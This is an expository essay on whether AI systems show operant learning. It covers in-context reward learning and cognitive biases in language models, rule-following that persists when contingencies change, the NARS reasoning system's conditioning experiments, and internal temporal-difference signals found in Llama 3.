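Researchers can also put a reward in the prompt by listing the model's earlier choices and what each one won, then asking it to choose again. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns lasts only as long as the list remains in the prompt. If "you won 10 points" makes the same choice more likely next time, the points are a reinforcer by their effect. But they work as a stimulus, because they are part of the text from which the model produces its next choice.

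In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave language models three such tasks, adapted from psychology experiments. The models learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. Suppose a slot machine pays either 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a player corrects its estimate of the average payout by 30 per cent of the error after a win but only 10 per cent after a loss. The estimate will settle around 0.75, where a win raises it by 0.075 and a loss lowers it by the same amount. The true average is 0.5, so the player ends up too optimistic about the machine it has been choosing.

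When Schubert and colleagues also told the models what reward the unchosen option would have given, the asymmetry reversed for that option, and the models learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones. Both tendencies make the model's own choice look better. The asymmetry disappeared when the task didn't imply that the model was choosing. The same patterns appeared in idealised learners that the researchers had trained to do well across many such tasks. This suggests that the asymmetry may be a useful way to learn in these tasks, and not just something language models picked up from human text.

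Language models can also make the same mistakes as people. In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama model chose repeatedly between pairs of options, with a full record of past payoffs in the prompt. Suppose option A pays 10 and always appears with one that pays 5, while option B pays 12 and always appears with one that pays 20. A learner that remembers only how each option compared with its partner will later prefer A to B, although B pays more. Both models showed a bias of this kind, as people and animals do. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate the payoffs from the record before choosing.

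### When a rule outweighs the results

People who have been told a rule often keep following it after it stops working. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. On each trial, a model chose to play rock–paper–scissors against either Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, one opponent was the better choice, giving the model a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent chance each of tying and losing. For the next 40, the odds were reversed, and the other opponent became the better choice.

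Some prompts included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which held in the first block but not the second. A player who always chose the weaker opponent would win about 28 games in each block, but would have to abandon the rule halfway through. The models adjusted less well to the change when given the rule. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the most rigid. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, affected the models differently and didn't help much overall.

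According to the abstract, all four models showed this insensitivity, but the journal's list of key findings describes Claude Opus 4.5 as having "remained flexible". The safest reading is that the effect varied from nearly complete to slight. The list also suggests that insensitivity to contingencies is "system-general" and not unique to humans. Four models trained on human writing are poor evidence for that, because they may have learned the insensitivity from that writing.

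Another possible explanation is simpler: a model sticks with Sam because it gives the rule in its instructions more weight than the list of results. A person is told the rule but experiences the wins and losses, whereas a language model gets both as text in the prompt, and developers train models to follow instructions. Some persistence is sensible, since the rule is evidence about Sam and a few losses could be bad luck, but it becomes a mistake as the losses mount up.

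### A system with operant learning built in

Robert Johansson's Machine Psychology programme uses a reasoning program that can record what its own actions lead to, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), rather than looking for conditioning in a system built for something else.

A researcher shows the program two symbols, then tells it that an event, G, is desirable. At first it has no relevant statements stored, so it acts at random. If it chooses left and G follows, it stores the statement that choosing left in this situation leads to G. Each statement has a *frequency*, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a *confidence*, the amount of evidence divided by that amount plus one. If choosing left has led to G three times out of four, the frequency is 0.75 and the confidence is 4/5, or 0.8.

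Johansson and Hammer (2026), in *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, review their own experiments with this system. It learned to choose the right symbol every time and continued to in a test without feedback. When they reversed which choice was right, it made the old choice a few times, then switched. In a harder task, it learned to pick whichever symbol matched a sample. It was trained only on green and blue but then also matched red and yellow correctly, because it had formed a rule with a blank in place of the colour.

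NARS stores the fact that an action leads to G separately from whether G is currently a goal. Telling it that G is desirable is like making a rat thirsty. If G stopped being a goal, NARS should stop acting to get it without having to try the action again, so it would pass a devaluation test, as a goal-directed rat does. A network trained by policy gradient has no such separation unless it develops one.

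But NARS gets little credit on the regularities test, because the test excludes built-in effects. NARS's designers gave it the ability to link actions with outcomes and to put blanks in its rules. The experiments show that these abilities are enough for some basic operant learning, but they don't show that rats learn by storing statements.

### From similar behaviour to mechanism

A rat, NARS and a language model whose prompt lists past results can all switch to a new choice when the old one stops being rewarded. Presumably the rat's synapses change, NARS revises the numbers attached to its statements, and only the text in the language model's prompt changes. Their similar behaviour is good evidence that all three respond to consequences, but very little evidence of how they do it.

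Researchers fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It still generally beat those models after other researchers removed crucial information about the tasks. A system that understood the experiments as people do should need that information, so some of the model's accuracy probably came from patterns in the sequences of choices rather than from understanding the tasks.

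Looking inside the system and interfering with it is more informative. In 2024, Can Demircan and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B as it solved simple reward-learning tasks in its prompt. They found patterns of internal activity that closely followed the temporal-difference error, and changing these patterns disrupted the model's estimates of how good each action was. The model had developed these patterns by learning to predict text. Its prediction errors helped it choose its next action within the prompt but, unlike the errors that train an actor–critic, did not change its weights.
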